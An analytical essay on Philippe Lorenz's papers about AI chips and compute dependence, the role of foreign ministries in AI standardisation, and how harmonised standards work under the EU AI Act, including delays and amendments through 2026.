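# Philippe Lorenz on AI chips, technical standards and the EU AI Act

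## Lorenz's career and his account of the AI industry and its chips, from 2019

Philippe Lorenz is a German policy analyst who writes about artificial intelligence (AI) and foreign policy. Between 2018 and 2021 he published a series of papers at Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (SNV), a Berlin technology policy think tank renamed interface in 2024. He argues that diplomats need to know what goes into AI, because a few countries hold the chips, computing power and skilled people that other countries need. He also wants diplomats to know who writes AI's technical standards, the mostly voluntary specifications of how a product or process should work, because standards affect trade and human rights. He worked first on AI's inputs, the most important of which are chips.

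Lorenz studied law in Passau and international relations at the Rhine-Waal University of Applied Sciences in Kleve, according to a biography by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. His earlier subjects included the digital side of Germany's energy transition and how automation changes occupations, which he studied in a project called Labour Market 4.0. He was still managing that project in January 2018, when he co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy* (2018) with Ben Scott and Stefan Heumann of SNV's management board. He and his colleague Kate Saslow lectured on the same subject in Frankfurt in February 2019, according to *Künstliche Intelligenz und Außenpolitik* (2019) by the media research institute Leibniz-HBI. By July 2019 he headed SNV's project on AI and foreign policy, and he was still writing for it in August 2021.

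The German Federal Foreign Office and the Mercator Foundation paid for that project, according to SNV's page for *Demystifying AI & AI Companies*. The papers carry the usual notice that their views are not necessarily the funders' own. Still, Lorenz repeatedly advises foreign ministries to do more about AI, and one of the project's two funders was a foreign ministry.

### The Foreign Office and Germany's AI strategy

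In the January 2018 paper, Scott and colleagues wrote that AI was "almost absent from the foreign policy agenda". They proposed that ministries begin with the tools they already had, such as embassy reporting, talks with allies and grants to civil society. They thought a single special office for AI would not be enough, since the technology would affect economic, security and human rights work.

Their economic worry was about concentration, because the United States and China had a long lead and a state without large technology companies of its own could come to depend on foreign AI that it had little power to control. They wrote that the most advanced AI hardware and software for future industries did not come from Europe, and that this round of technology might be Europe's last chance to join the leaders. The claim about hardware has thin support, since its footnote cites a market research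 firm's comparison of eleven software platforms for internet-connected devices.

Six months later Lorenz helped to write *Outline for a German Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Harhoff, Heumann and colleagues, 2018). He and his co-authors wanted the government to build up an "ecosystem" of researchers, companies, investors and users, and to stop relying on single research programmes. They estimated that federal spending on AI research would be about €27 million a year from 2018 to 2021, enough to pay about 335 researchers. They argued that Germany was too small to act alone and should start an initiative with France to prompt the rest of the EU to act. They also wanted a European debate about foreign takeovers, arguing that Chinese companies should not have open access to advanced European technology if China shut European companies out of its market and limited takeovers of its own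 firms.

These are foreign policy questions, yet the four authors gave the Foreign Office no part in answering them. The government seems to have left it out too. It adopted its AI strategy on 15 November 2018, according to *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a page on its digital policy site, de.digital. The strategy itself, the German Federal Government's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018), lists the ministries of research, economic affairs and labour as its developers. In *Machine politics*, a paper for the European Council on Foreign Relations, Ulrike Franke and Paola Sartori (2019) found that the German strategy almost completely neglected military and security matters, unlike the French one. They attributed this to fear of losing economic opportunities. The gap that Lorenz and his co-authors had described in January 2018 therefore remained a year and a half later, and he wrote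 his next paper for the foreign policy makers who had been left out.

### What diplomats should know about AI companies

Lorenz and Saslow wrote *Demystifying AI and AI Companies*, dated July 2019, as a primer. They begin by complaining that governments were adopting AI strategies and worrying about foreign takeovers while understanding poorly what AI is. They explain that most of the international conversation concerns one branch of AI, machine learning, in which a program picks up patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. They break machine learning down into data, software, hardware and human talent.

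They also sort companies by capability, into early-stage ventures, larger companies that use AI, and AI platforms. The sorting matters most when somebody wants to buy one. A foreign buyer who takes over a start-up with fifteen employees mainly gets the employees. A car maker that uses AI has data and customers, but it probably gets its computing power from another company, often a platform such as Google, which uses AI in its own products and also rents out the means to build it. A diplomat who reports all such deals as "AI acquisitions" will miss whether the buyer gained employees, data and customers, or the means to build AI.

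Lorenz and Saslow conclude that embassies should track where the ingredients of AI and the companies are, and that foreign ministries should then explain to the rest of the government what the pattern means. This would cost little, since the embassies already exist. But it assumes that an embassy has someone who can tell a platform from a start-up that markets itself well, and Scott and colleagues had warned that ministries would find such people hard to recruit and keep.

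By 2021 Lorenz was calling the ingredients "industrial inputs" and had added to his list. *AI Standardization and Foreign Policy* (Lorenz, 2021) lists research institutes, a large pool of talent, links between universities and business, data, computing power from very large cloud providers, research spending and venture capital. The 2018 outline, which has four authors, covers most of these in more detail, and together the two papers show how each input works and where Europe stood.

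Data comes first because machine learning needs examples, often in huge numbers. Harhoff and colleagues thought that Europe had already lost the contest for the largest data sets to American and Chinese internet platforms. They suggested competing on quality, on data from industrial machines, and on methods that need fewer examples. Companies could also pool their data under a rule of reciprocity, which gives access only to those that contribute. German credit bureaus and similar organisations have worked this way for decades.

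Software covers the algorithms by which a model learns and the programs that run them. It is the easiest input to copy because researchers publish many of their methods and companies give away some of the tools. A country can therefore use software it did not write.

Large American companies offered German researchers much of the academic freedom of a university at far better pay, and Harhoff and colleagues proposed a programme to bring a hundred of them back. Lorenz cautioned in 2021 that the best research depends on people moving freely between countries, so a state that tried to keep its talent at home would damage the research it wanted to protect.

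According to the outline, foreign investors were buying successful German and European firms very early. It called for more public venture capital so that founders would have other ways to grow.

The longer list of 2021 describes the industry more accurately, but the four items of 2019 are easier for an embassy to use. A diplomat can count data centres or departing researchers, but it is much less clear what to count when monitoring the "innovation ecosystem". The longer list does explain why Lorenz thinks that AI falls between ministries, since no single department is in charge of chips, visas, research budgets and takeovers. SNV points out on its project page, *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy*, that foreign policy officers have tools for several of these inputs, including export controls, foreign investment screening and visa rules, but had not yet applied them to AI.

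### Chips and rented computers

Hardware is the input where Europe looked weakest. Training a neural network, the kind of model behind most recent AI, consists largely of multiplying very large tables of numbers. A graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip first developed to draw images on a screen, can do far more of these multiplications at once than a conventional processor can, so GPUs became the standard AI chips (chips that speed up the training or running of AI models).

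In 2018 US companies dominated the GPU market and Chinese ones were catching up quickly, according to Harhoff and colleagues. They named several European chip companies, including the British firms Arm and Graphcore and the French firm Kalray, but found none that truly competed with the Americans. Japan's SoftBank had already bought Arm in 2016 and went on to buy Graphcore in 2024, and Britain has since left the EU.

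Companies usually rent time on such chips from a cloud provider over the internet, and few buy them in quantity. Google rented out its own AI chips this way in 2018, and customers could rent Nvidia's from the American companies Amazon, Microsoft, Google, IBM and Oracle. European companies that used machine learning already depended on these services. The outline called this dependence "not an issue" so long as the computing power "remains accessible and affordable".

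Harhoff and colleagues used ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications supplier, as their example of what happens when access ends. In April 2018 the US Department of Commerce stopped American companies from selling ZTE chips and other parts, to punish it for its response to an earlier case about sanctions on Iran. The ban cut ZTE off from technology it needed for 5G networks. President Trump then linked the matter to his trade dispute with China. This last step alarmed Harhoff and colleagues because a legal penalty had become something to bargain with, and the EU also relied on American technology.

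Lorenz made the argument more general in 2021. He wrote that states had come to see AI as an economic asset that brings political strength, and that to use it they must control its main inputs. In his view, both allies and rivals of the United States "seem to depend" on it for at least the two most vital inputs, computing power and algorithms. His examples for computing power are that US companies design the most advanced AI chips and US cloud providers rent it out. He gives no example for algorithms at that point, and that half of the claim turned out to be weaker.

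Lorenz was more concerned about older industries that would come to need AI from abroad, such as cars and machinery, than about European AI companies. A hypothetical example is a German gearbox maker that rents American computers to train a model to spot faulty parts in photographs.

| What the company needs | Who supplies it | If the supply stops |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of good and faulty gears | The company's own factory | Unlikely to happen |
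| Training software | Mostly free packages, many from US companies | The company keeps the copy it has |
| Computing time | A US cloud provider | Training halts until the company finds another provider |
| The chips in the provider's data centre | US designers and, for the most part, factories in Taiwan | Every provider runs short, and prices rise |
| Engineers | A labour market in which US companies pay more | The project slows down |

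The two rows about computing describe the serious risks. The gearbox maker can replace a cloud provider that raises its prices, though switching would take time and some rewriting of code. A shortage of chips is worse, because the next provider probably uses the same ones. But once the company has trained its model, it can download it and run it in the factory, so an interruption would hurt only when it wanted to train again. A fault detector is also a small model, so the company could buy a few GPUs and keep them in reserve. Lorenz's argument is therefore stronger for companies that train large models, and for manufacturers that rent a large model and need it every day.

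### How the argument stands now

The companies that Europe would need for an alternative have themselves partnered with American suppliers. In spring 2026 the German translation company DeepL was partnering with Amazon's cloud business, and Mistral, the French developer of language models, was building its models with Nvidia, as Kaltheuner and Saari (2026) report in *What Europe's AI Market Actually Looks Like*. These are two of Europe's strongest AI companies, though they may have just chosen the best supplier. Kaltheuner and Saari also argue, in a summary by the AI Now Institute, which studies the AI industry, that more supply and demand in Europe will not by themselves disentangle its market from the dominant US firms.

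It went differently with algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step, and let anybody download it and run it on their own machines. European companies no longer have to get a strong model from American companies. But DeepSeek had trained its models on Nvidia chips, which seems to support the other half of what Lorenz wrote.

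The warning about export controls has held up best. When Lorenz wrote in 2021, the United States had put particular Chinese AI companies, such as SenseTime and iFlytek, on its Entity List, so suppliers needed a licence to sell to them. In October 2022 it restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China as a whole. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped sales of such chips to most countries. Germany and France were exempt, but Poland and Portugal were not. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply with it. No European data centre went without chips as a result, but for four months American officials had divided EU members into those that could buy freely and those that faced a cap. This is very close to the outcome feared in the 2018 outline.

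### Making chips at home or being hard to do without

One answer is for Europe to make its own chips. The argument, based on episodes like ZTE's, is that a buyer unsure of future supply needs a source that no foreign government can cut off. Scott and colleagues added a more pragmatic reason in 2018, that talk of sovereignty can be used politically to make room for European industry. The EU's 2023 Chips Act set a goal of producing a fifth of the world's chips by 2030.

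However, a share of production is an odd measure for this problem. Most chips go into cars, appliances and telephones, and a new factory for car chips does not help a company that needs GPUs. Lorenz described an American strength in designing AI chips and owning the clouds that rent them out, and a new factory provides neither. Europe's planned AI "gigafactories", large computing centres for training the most advanced models, would address the cloud part. They would most likely run on American-designed chips, and Kaltheuner and Saari report that companies that had bid to build them were threatening to withdraw.

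The other answer, which Lorenz leans towards, is to accept dependence and make sure that it is mutual. He wrote in 2021 that Europe should strengthen its interdependencies with the United States, and manage its dependencies where they might harm its competitiveness. He does not name the interdependencies, but the obvious candidate is ASML, the Dutch company that alone sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced chips. Nvidia designs its chips in California and has them made in Taiwan, in a factory that depends on ASML's machines. If Europe held several positions like this, imposing an export ban on it would be risky. Building those positions would also cost far less than copying the whole American industry.

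A position like ASML's gives Europe influence only if European governments decide how to use it. The Netherlands has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019 under pressure from the US government, which also has a say over the machines because American companies supply important parts. So far, Europe's strongest source of influence has mostly served American policy, which may or may not have been in Europe's interest too.

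Lorenz's formula also doesn't settle which dependencies are harmful enough to spend money on. His only test is competitiveness, which would cover almost anything. European governments have not settled the question either. *Toward Technological Sovereignty*, from the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi) in Berlin, finds that officials now accept that technology, economic, security and foreign policy belong together, much as Lorenz had urged. But it also finds that in many areas of technology, Germany and Europe still lack clear priorities for managing their dependencies.

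## Who writes the rules for AI: Lorenz's papers of 2020 and 2021

Lorenz's next two papers are about who decides how people should build AI. By 2020 diplomats were already negotiating over AI ethics in several international organisations. Engineers were working on the same subject in standards bodies, mostly without diplomats taking part.

### A map for diplomats

Lorenz's September 2020 paper, *AI Governance through Political Fora and Standards Developing Organizations*, maps the political forums and standards bodies involved in AI governance. The political forums include the United Nations (UN), the European Commission and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. The standards bodies include the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which covers electrical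 technology, and the standards association of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society. Foreign ministries have little time or money for such work, so Lorenz offered the map to help them choose where to spend both.

The two groups discuss the same topics, but governments negotiate in the political forums and often end up with non-binding principles, while companies dominate the standards bodies and agree on specifications that engineers can build to. There are some formal links between the two. The European Commission, for instance, is a liaison to SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI. It can read the committee's documents, send experts and propose new work, but it can't vote.

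Lorenz concluded that diplomatic talks on AI ethics would be useless unless they led to concrete policies. A diplomat might spend a year getting the word "fairness" into a declaration while a working group elsewhere decided how companies should measure it.

This still holds for the most ambitious agreement since then, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a binding treaty that opened for signature in 2024. Hoxtell explains in *Anchoring Global AI Governance* that its negotiators kept to general principles because detailed rules could soon be out of date and might put off signatories. Others therefore have to supply the detail.

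Lorenz's map is now dated. Global Partners Digital (2023), a human rights organisation, counted more than 50 active international initiatives on AI governance. Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* describes a database with over 700 AI standards and technical reports. No foreign ministry could follow all of this, so Lorenz's advice to choose carefully is more useful now than in 2020. The two groups have also moved closer together. IDOS (2026), a German development research institute, reports that participants in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026 discussed how to make both regulations and technical systems work across borders.

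### The argument of 2021

In August 2021 Lorenz published *AI Standardization and Foreign Policy*, which built on the map to argue for action. The paper came out of the same Foreign Office-funded project, in which SNV worked with the ministry's Policy Planning Unit. Its argument has four premises.

The least controversial is that standards open markets. Products that follow the same standard work together, and a buyer abroad knows what to expect from them. A government can also misuse standards to keep foreign products out by favouring specifications that mainly its own companies meet. Because standards affect trade, economics ministries have traditionally dealt with them. Lorenz gives the example of a commission for reducing technical trade barriers, which the German economics ministry agreed with China in 2011. He thought such far-reaching cooperation needed diplomats too.

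He also argues that standards turn ethical principles into technical requirements. The IEEE had a series of projects on transparency, privacy, bias and safe failure, and SC 42 had projects on bias and risk. Someone building a "transparent" system needs to know what it should record and who may see the records. Lorenz infers that the people who write such specifications help decide how well human rights are protected, including in countries that import the systems.

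Standards can do less to protect rights than Lorenz assumes. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (2024) argues that no standard can certify compliance with fundamental rights, because violations depend heavily on context and a court has to judge them. Lewis, Hogan and colleagues (2020), in *Global Challenges in the Standardization of Ethics for Trustworthy AI*, add that societies rank rights differently and make different trade-offs between them. A standard can still encourage good practice, for example by getting companies to test for bias before they sell a product, and that is worth a foreign ministry's attention.

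Lorenz's third premise is that states now use standards strategically. Chinese officials and companies had taken on more chairs and secretariats in the international bodies, and China was exporting its own standards through the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of infrastructure projects abroad. Lorenz also points out that American technology companies had been driving standards in their industry for years. In a statement to the German parliament, Ringhof likewise observed that geopolitical tension had begun to affect standards bodies, which had long been free of it.

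The last premise is that European foreign ministries were absent. Lorenz gives no attendance figures, though he drew on a workshop in February 2021 and expert interviews by Saslow. He is probably right, since he reports that national standards bodies struggled to attract civil servants of any kind, and that those who did come were most likely from economics ministries.

### How a standard is made

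One project on Lorenz's list, ISO/IEC TR 24027, deals with bias in AI systems. SC 42 was still working on it when he wrote, and ISO and IEC published it in November 2021.

A national body, such as Germany's DIN, normally proposes such a project, and the other members vote on whether to take it up. Some of them must also promise to send experts. SC 42 gave the bias project to its working group on trustworthiness, where people from companies, universities and occasionally civil society wrote the drafts. Each participating country also has a "mirror committee", which discusses the drafts, sends in comments and decides how the country will vote.

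In the working group, an expert's reputation matters more than nationality. Formal votes come later, and each country has one vote. A full international standard needs the support of two-thirds of the committee's participating members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it. TR 24027 needed only a simple majority because it is a technical report, which gives information but sets no requirements.

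The report describes several measures of fairness, which can conflict. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for 64 jobs, and the employer considers 50 of the men and 30 of the women qualified. Equality of opportunity requires that qualified applicants have the same chance of being hired in both groups. The employer would satisfy it by hiring 40 men and 24 women, 80% of the qualified applicants in each group. Demographic parity requires the same chance for all applicants, qualified or not, which would mean hiring 32 men and 32 women, two more women than the employer considers qualified. The employer's idea of "qualified" may also be biased.

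TR 24027 leaves the choice of measure open. If a later standard required a particular measure, a few dozen experts would have settled a question about discrimination on which political parties disagree. This is the strongest argument for Lorenz's interest in working groups, and it holds even if standards can't certify anyone's rights.

### Do international standards replace national ones?

Lorenz writes that standards from the international bodies "supersede any competing national standards" and that all member states adopt them. This is wrong for ISO and IEC, whose members may adopt an international standard, change it or ignore it. World Trade Organization rules put some pressure on governments by requiring them to base technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. FHI, a former research institute at Oxford University, pointed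 out that other institutions can also enforce standards that are voluntary in name. But neither kind of pressure removes competing national standards.

His description does fit CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies whose joint committee JTC 21 works on AI. When they adopt a European standard, each national member must publish it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting ones. An international standard creates these obligations only if CEN and CENELEC adopt it as a European standard, which their agreements with ISO and IEC make easier. They adopted TR 24027 in 2023, but as a technical report, so national members did not have to withdraw conflicting standards.

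Lorenz makes a smaller mistake about voting. He writes that CEN and CENELEC also give each country one vote, but they weight votes on European standards by population, which gives Germany far more influence than Malta.

These corrections would change where a ministry sends its people. A German official who wants a specification to apply across Europe should start with CEN and CENELEC, where Germany's vote counts for more and the resulting standard replaces national ones. At ISO, Germany has the same vote as any other member, and each country then decides whether to adopt the standard. Lorenz's advice to begin with the national body still holds, because that body votes at both the European and international levels.

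### Four strategies compared

To show how states use standards, Lorenz compared the strategies of the United States, China, the EU and Germany in an annex.

| | Documents compared | Main focus | Promotion abroad, in Lorenz's rating | Personal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal plan for AI standards (2019) and report of the National Security Commission on AI (2021) | Defence and leadership | Strong | Wider access to federal data for training AI |
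| China | White paper on AI standards (2018) and Communist Party proposal for the five-year plan (2020) | Economic growth and leadership | Strong | Public data for training AI and for state surveillance |
| EU | CEN and CENELEC road map (2020) | Regulation and "human-centric" AI | Medium | Privacy and a global framework for data protection |
| Germany | Road map by DIN and its electrical counterpart DKE (2020) | Regulation and "human-centric" AI | Weak | Data protection as a sign of quality |

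The Chinese white paper described international AI standards as in their infancy and advised the government to take advantage of this. The American plan told federal agencies to champion US priorities around the world. In Lorenz's reading, the CEN and CENELEC road map was mostly about the EU's own market and values, although it did call for Europeans to contribute more to international standards. The German road map contained even less on international work.

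The comparison is uneven, however. For the United States and China, Lorenz added documents about national power: a security commission's report and a ruling party's economic programme. For the EU and Germany, he used only road maps by standards bodies, which have no foreign policy. Some of the contrast therefore comes from his choice of documents. The American plan and the Chinese white paper show international ambition even without the additions, so he is probably right about the direction of the difference, but the annex is weak evidence of its size.

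He also treats the lack of a foreign policy angle as a fault in the European approach, though it isn't obviously one. A road map that lists the standards companies need may serve them better than one that presents standards as a contest with China. The International Chamber of Commerce's *AI governance and standards* (2025) warns that separate national or regional requirements raise costs for companies of every size. If every government followed the American and Chinese examples, there would probably be more of these separate requirements.

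### Watching or taking part

Lorenz offers foreign ministries two courses of action, which he calls passive and active.

A ministry on the passive course collects information and pays others to take part. Embassies would report on how countries position themselves in the standards bodies, starting with the national bodies, which know what is going on internationally. Diplomats would also ask companies about their concerns. Lorenz writes that governments had until then seen standards work mostly as a matter of industrial policy. Reporting may cost more than it seems to, since he concedes that a ministry which wants its own information from the working groups must either employ staff who can attend them for years or hire outside observers.

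The passive course also includes grants to civil society. Working groups meet year-round and all over the world, which favours large companies. Lorenz cites an estimate by the American policy analyst Melanie Hart that paying one engineer to work on proposals and attend the meetings costs about $300,000 a year. At that rate, a $3 million annual grant programme would pay for ten people. That is a small sum for a foreign ministry, but few human rights organisations could raise it themselves.

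In the active approach, diplomats join the national standards body's committees and, through them, the international working groups. They add human rights and relations with allies to national standards strategies that deal mainly with industry. They also work with other ministries to identify standards that endanger human rights, much as foreign and economics ministries already cooperate on export controls.

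Lorenz modeled this cooperation on a proposal by the US National Security Commission on AI. The commission called for a group with five full-time staff from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US agency for measurement and standards, and one each from six other parts of the government, including the Defense and State Departments. Lorenz wanted European foreign ministries to push for similar groups in their own countries.

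Lorenz's position on joining the committees changed after 2020. In the mapping paper, he wrote that policy makers generally had no access to standards bodies, either because the rules kept them out or because they lacked the expertise. A year later, he wrote that diplomats could join national working groups if they chose to. The lack of expertise remained a problem.

### The limits he concedes

Companies run the standard-setting process, and Lorenz admits that diplomats can't stop them from using standards to gain market access and make products work together. Standards also have little political legitimacy, because the people who write them represent only part of society. He thinks adding more civil servants would not fix this unless a parliament or another constitutional body had nominated them. Experts already suspect governments of wanting to use standards for political purposes, so he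 advises diplomats to "play by the rules of the game" and not force their goals on the other participants.

Other writers take the problem of legitimacy further. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) contrasts AI standards with those that stopped boilers from exploding. Everyone wanted boilers not to explode, so engineers could work out the details without much public oversight. AI standards raise questions on which the public disagrees, and the private bodies that answer them are not accountable to it. The public also has to pay to read the standards. The fourteen AI standards that ISO had produced by summer 2022 cost about $2,500 when bought for the article. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) explains that ISO and IEC depend partly on such sales.

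If the questions are political, giving a diplomat a seat is an odd remedy. Diplomats, like engineers, are not elected, and Lorenz wants them to keep quiet about geopolitics while the engineers look for agreement. He gives a better answer almost in passing, when he writes that standards bodies cannot fill gaps left by political institutions. On that view, governments should first decide which kinds of unfairness are unacceptable, and engineers should then work out how to test for them. Diplomats would do most of their work negotiating laws before the working group meets, then follow the technical work to see whether it matches what governments agreed.

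So only part of his advice holds up. A ministry can still report on the process and coordinate with other ministries, since neither requires a right to steer it. His weakest proposal is to send diplomats into working groups, because this takes years and they would have to compete with specialists in the specialists' own field. Whether they would be welcome is a smaller concern, as even the ICC says that governments can bring useful expertise to the work. A ministry would do better to send an engineer who understands human rights law than a diplomat who has taken a course on AI.

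Grants are a stronger proposal, although they can't do everything Lorenz hoped. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, found that more participation by civil society would bring in a wider range of views but was unlikely to supply the political and legal guidance that standards writers need. A foreign ministry that pays campaigners to take part also risks appearing to influence the process indirectly. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) therefore calls for funding that is both independent and sustained. In practice, this would mean grants that last several years and let the organisation decide its own positions.

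### What foreign ministries have done since

EU foreign ministers included international standards in their conclusions on digital diplomacy in July 2022, but there is little public sign that their ministries now send people to AI working groups or regularly pay for others to go. The European Commission's standardisation strategy of February 2022 came from its industry and internal market side, the division of labour that Lorenz had criticised.

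Civil society does have a larger role in AI standardisation now. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), JTC 21 has a task group on inclusiveness that reviews the newsletter, which covers AI standards for outsiders, and the European Trade Union Confederation provides its secretariat. This help comes from trade unions, however, and Wyckoff (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, still saw a need to broaden access to the global standards bodies, especially for low- and middle-income countries.

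Diplomats outside Europe have shown some interest in AI standards. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI, 2024) thanked officials at Australia's foreign ministry for feedback on its work on AI standards, and a senior official from India's foreign ministry gave the keynote at a launch event in Delhi in October 2023. This is much less than joining a working group, but it suggests that both ministries saw standards as part of their job.

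In 2023, Britain and the United States also took a route that Lorenz did not foresee by setting up AI safety institutes, whose technical staff test advanced models and can contribute to standards. These staff have the expertise he worried diplomats would lack. But the institutes belong to Britain's science and technology ministry and the US Department of Commerce, so foreign ministries still depend on colleagues elsewhere in government to learn what the engineers are deciding.

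## Harmonised standards in the EU AI Act: Lorenz's reading of 2021 and what followed

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, four months before Lorenz published *AI Standardization and Foreign Policy*, and the EU adopted it in 2024. The Act bans a few uses of AI and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or AI that keeps a medical device safe. The provider (the company that develops a system and puts it on the market) must manage risks, use suitable data and make sure that people can oversee the system. These requirements are broad, and the Act leaves much of the detail open.

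Lorenz saw early that standards bodies would supply the detail of the AI Act, writing in 2021 that Article 40 of the draft "leaves the door wide open for AI standards". Article 40 covers harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request to give technical detail to an EU law. A high-risk system that follows them gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities start by assuming it meets the requirements those standards cover. Lorenz thought this showed that technical standards also help to protect fundamental rights. He didn't say whether he thought the arrangement was good.

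Lorenz overstated the effect of harmonised standards. He wrote that companies which implement them "abide by" the draft Act's provisions for high-risk uses. But implementing a standard creates only a presumption of conformity. An authority can rebut it by showing that the system breaks the law anyway, and it doesn't cover requirements that the standard leaves out.

When Lorenz wrote, CEN and CENELEC had just created JTC 21. Documents published with the draft Act suggested that the standards should be ready by the time the law applied. Lorenz said this "could be years", and thought it would give diplomats enough time to learn how European standardisation works. One of the people he thanked for comments, Sebastian Hallensleben, later chaired JTC 21.

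### From request to presumption

The EU has used this method for decades to regulate products such as toys and lifts. *Generative AI and international standardization* (2025), an article by JTC 21's chair, refers readers to the "Blue Guide", the Commission's handbook on those product rules. The adopted AI Act follows the same steps.

The Commission first sends the standards bodies a request that names the subjects and sets a deadline. Its May 2023 request to CEN and CENELEC listed ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. JTC 21's experts then write the drafts, and the national members comment and vote on them.

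Next, the European Commission reviews the substance of the finished standard to check that it accurately reflects the law, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. The presumption of conformity begins only then. Before publication, following the standard may well improve a company's product, but it gives the company no legal advantage.

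In the last stage, supervision, national authorities can demand a provider's documents, test its system and order it to correct the system or take it off the market. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, the Commission's AI Office instead supervises most systems whose developer also made the general-purpose AI model inside them.

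### A company that sells hiring software

Suppose a company with forty employees sells software that ranks job applications. It is 2028, the high-risk rules apply, and the Official Journal lists harmonised standards for all of them.

The company has to look for and correct bias in its data. The Act sets no test for this, so the company uses the standard, which sets out which groups to compare, how to compare them and what records to keep. The company may also need to know applicants' ethnic origin, which data protection law normally stops it from using. The amended Act allows this only when other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not work, and a standard could set out how to check that. The company then lists the standards in its technical documentation, assesses its own product, signs a declaration of conformity and enters the software in an EU database.

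A year later an authority asks how the company tested for bias. The company shows that it followed the standard. The authority must initially presume that this was enough, but it can still investigate. If it finds that the software marks down people with career breaks, most of whom are women, it can order the company to fix the software. It may also conclude that the standard itself is flawed.

Without a harmonised standard on bias, the company would have the same duties but would have to work out its own test and explain in detail why it satisfies the Act. It could borrow a measure of fairness from ISO and IEC's technical report on bias, TR 24027, but this would give it no presumption of conformity. Such measures can conflict, so the authority might prefer a different one, and the company would not know whether it had chosen correctly until the authority or a court decided. A large competitor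 can more easily afford lawyers to deal with that uncertainty than a company with forty employees.

The company needs no outside auditor in either case. Of the sensitive uses that the Act lists as high-risk, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, can require one. Standards matter more for these systems because a provider that applies harmonised standards in full may assess itself, while one that doesn't must pay an independent body to do it. For hiring software, a standard mainly saves the provider from having to devise and defend its own method.

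A rejected applicant can go to court whether or not the company followed a standard. Under EU equality law, if the applicant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove there was none. The employer could cite the software's compliance with the AI Act as evidence, but the Act's presumption would not decide the case.

So standards help enforce the law only in a limited sense. They are voluntary, and authorities enforce the Act itself. A provider may ignore every standard if it meets the Act's requirements in another way. But most companies will probably follow the standards because that is the cheapest way to get legal certainty, and inspectors with little experience of AI will probably use them as a checklist. If so, the people who write the standards will have a large say in what counts as good evidence of compliance.

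### The standards are late

The Commission wanted the standards by April 2025. That month, Kroet (2025) reported in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* that CEN and CENELEC were behind schedule and would probably finish in 2026. In June the Commission updated its request and moved the deadline to August 2025, which was hardly realistic given the expected delay. The standards bodies missed both dates, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated in October 2026.

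| Deadline | Who set it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | The Commission, in May 2023 | Missed |
| August 2025 | The Commission, in June 2025 | Missed |
| Last quarter of 2026 | CEN and CENELEC, in October 2025 | One standard published and the rest in development as of 21 October 2026 |

Some delay was likely from the start. The Commission sent its first request more than a year before the EU adopted the Act, so JTC 21 was drafting standards for a law that politicians were still changing. The Commission also allowed less than two years for standards on ten subjects, although a single European standard often takes about three.

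In October 2025 the two bodies' technical boards adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that they asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. This probably saves time, but it also leaves the drafting to fewer people, and experts from small organisations are the least likely to be among them because they struggle to attend regularly.

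The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. It covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises, checks and documents its work over the life of a system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it "changes everything". The standard gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission published the reference in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

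That is an exaggeration. The hiring software company could have an exemplary quality management system and still sell a biased product, because EN 18286 covers the company's procedures, and the standards on data and bias are still to come. The standard is also less urgent for smaller companies, because the July 2026 amendment lets most small and medium-sized firms meet some of the quality management duties in a simplified way.

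The legal effect of EN 18286 is also a little unclear, although the standard is meant to provide legal certainty. In its 2025 request, the European Commission described the presumption of conformity as covering Articles 9 to 15, but the duty to have a quality management system is in Article 17. The July 2026 amendment mentions a presumption for the part of the Act that contains Article 17, so the standard probably gives one.

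### The law waits for the standards

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council postponed them with an amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, that entered into force six days before that date, on 27 July. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, 16 months later than planned. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

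The legislators blamed the delay partly on late standards and partly on member states being slow to set up the authorities that would supervise the Act, so JTC 21 isn't solely responsible. Other parts of the law went ahead on 2 August 2026, when the Commission and national authorities started enforcing the rules already in force and new transparency rules, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

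The Commission had originally proposed that the high-risk duties start to apply some months after it confirmed that standards or other support were available, and no later than the two dates above. The pace of a private committee would then have helped determine when a law took effect, and companies with seats on that committee would have had a reason to work slowly. Parliament and Council kept only the fixed dates. The duties will now apply in December 2027 even if the standards are late again, unless the legislators postpone them a second time.

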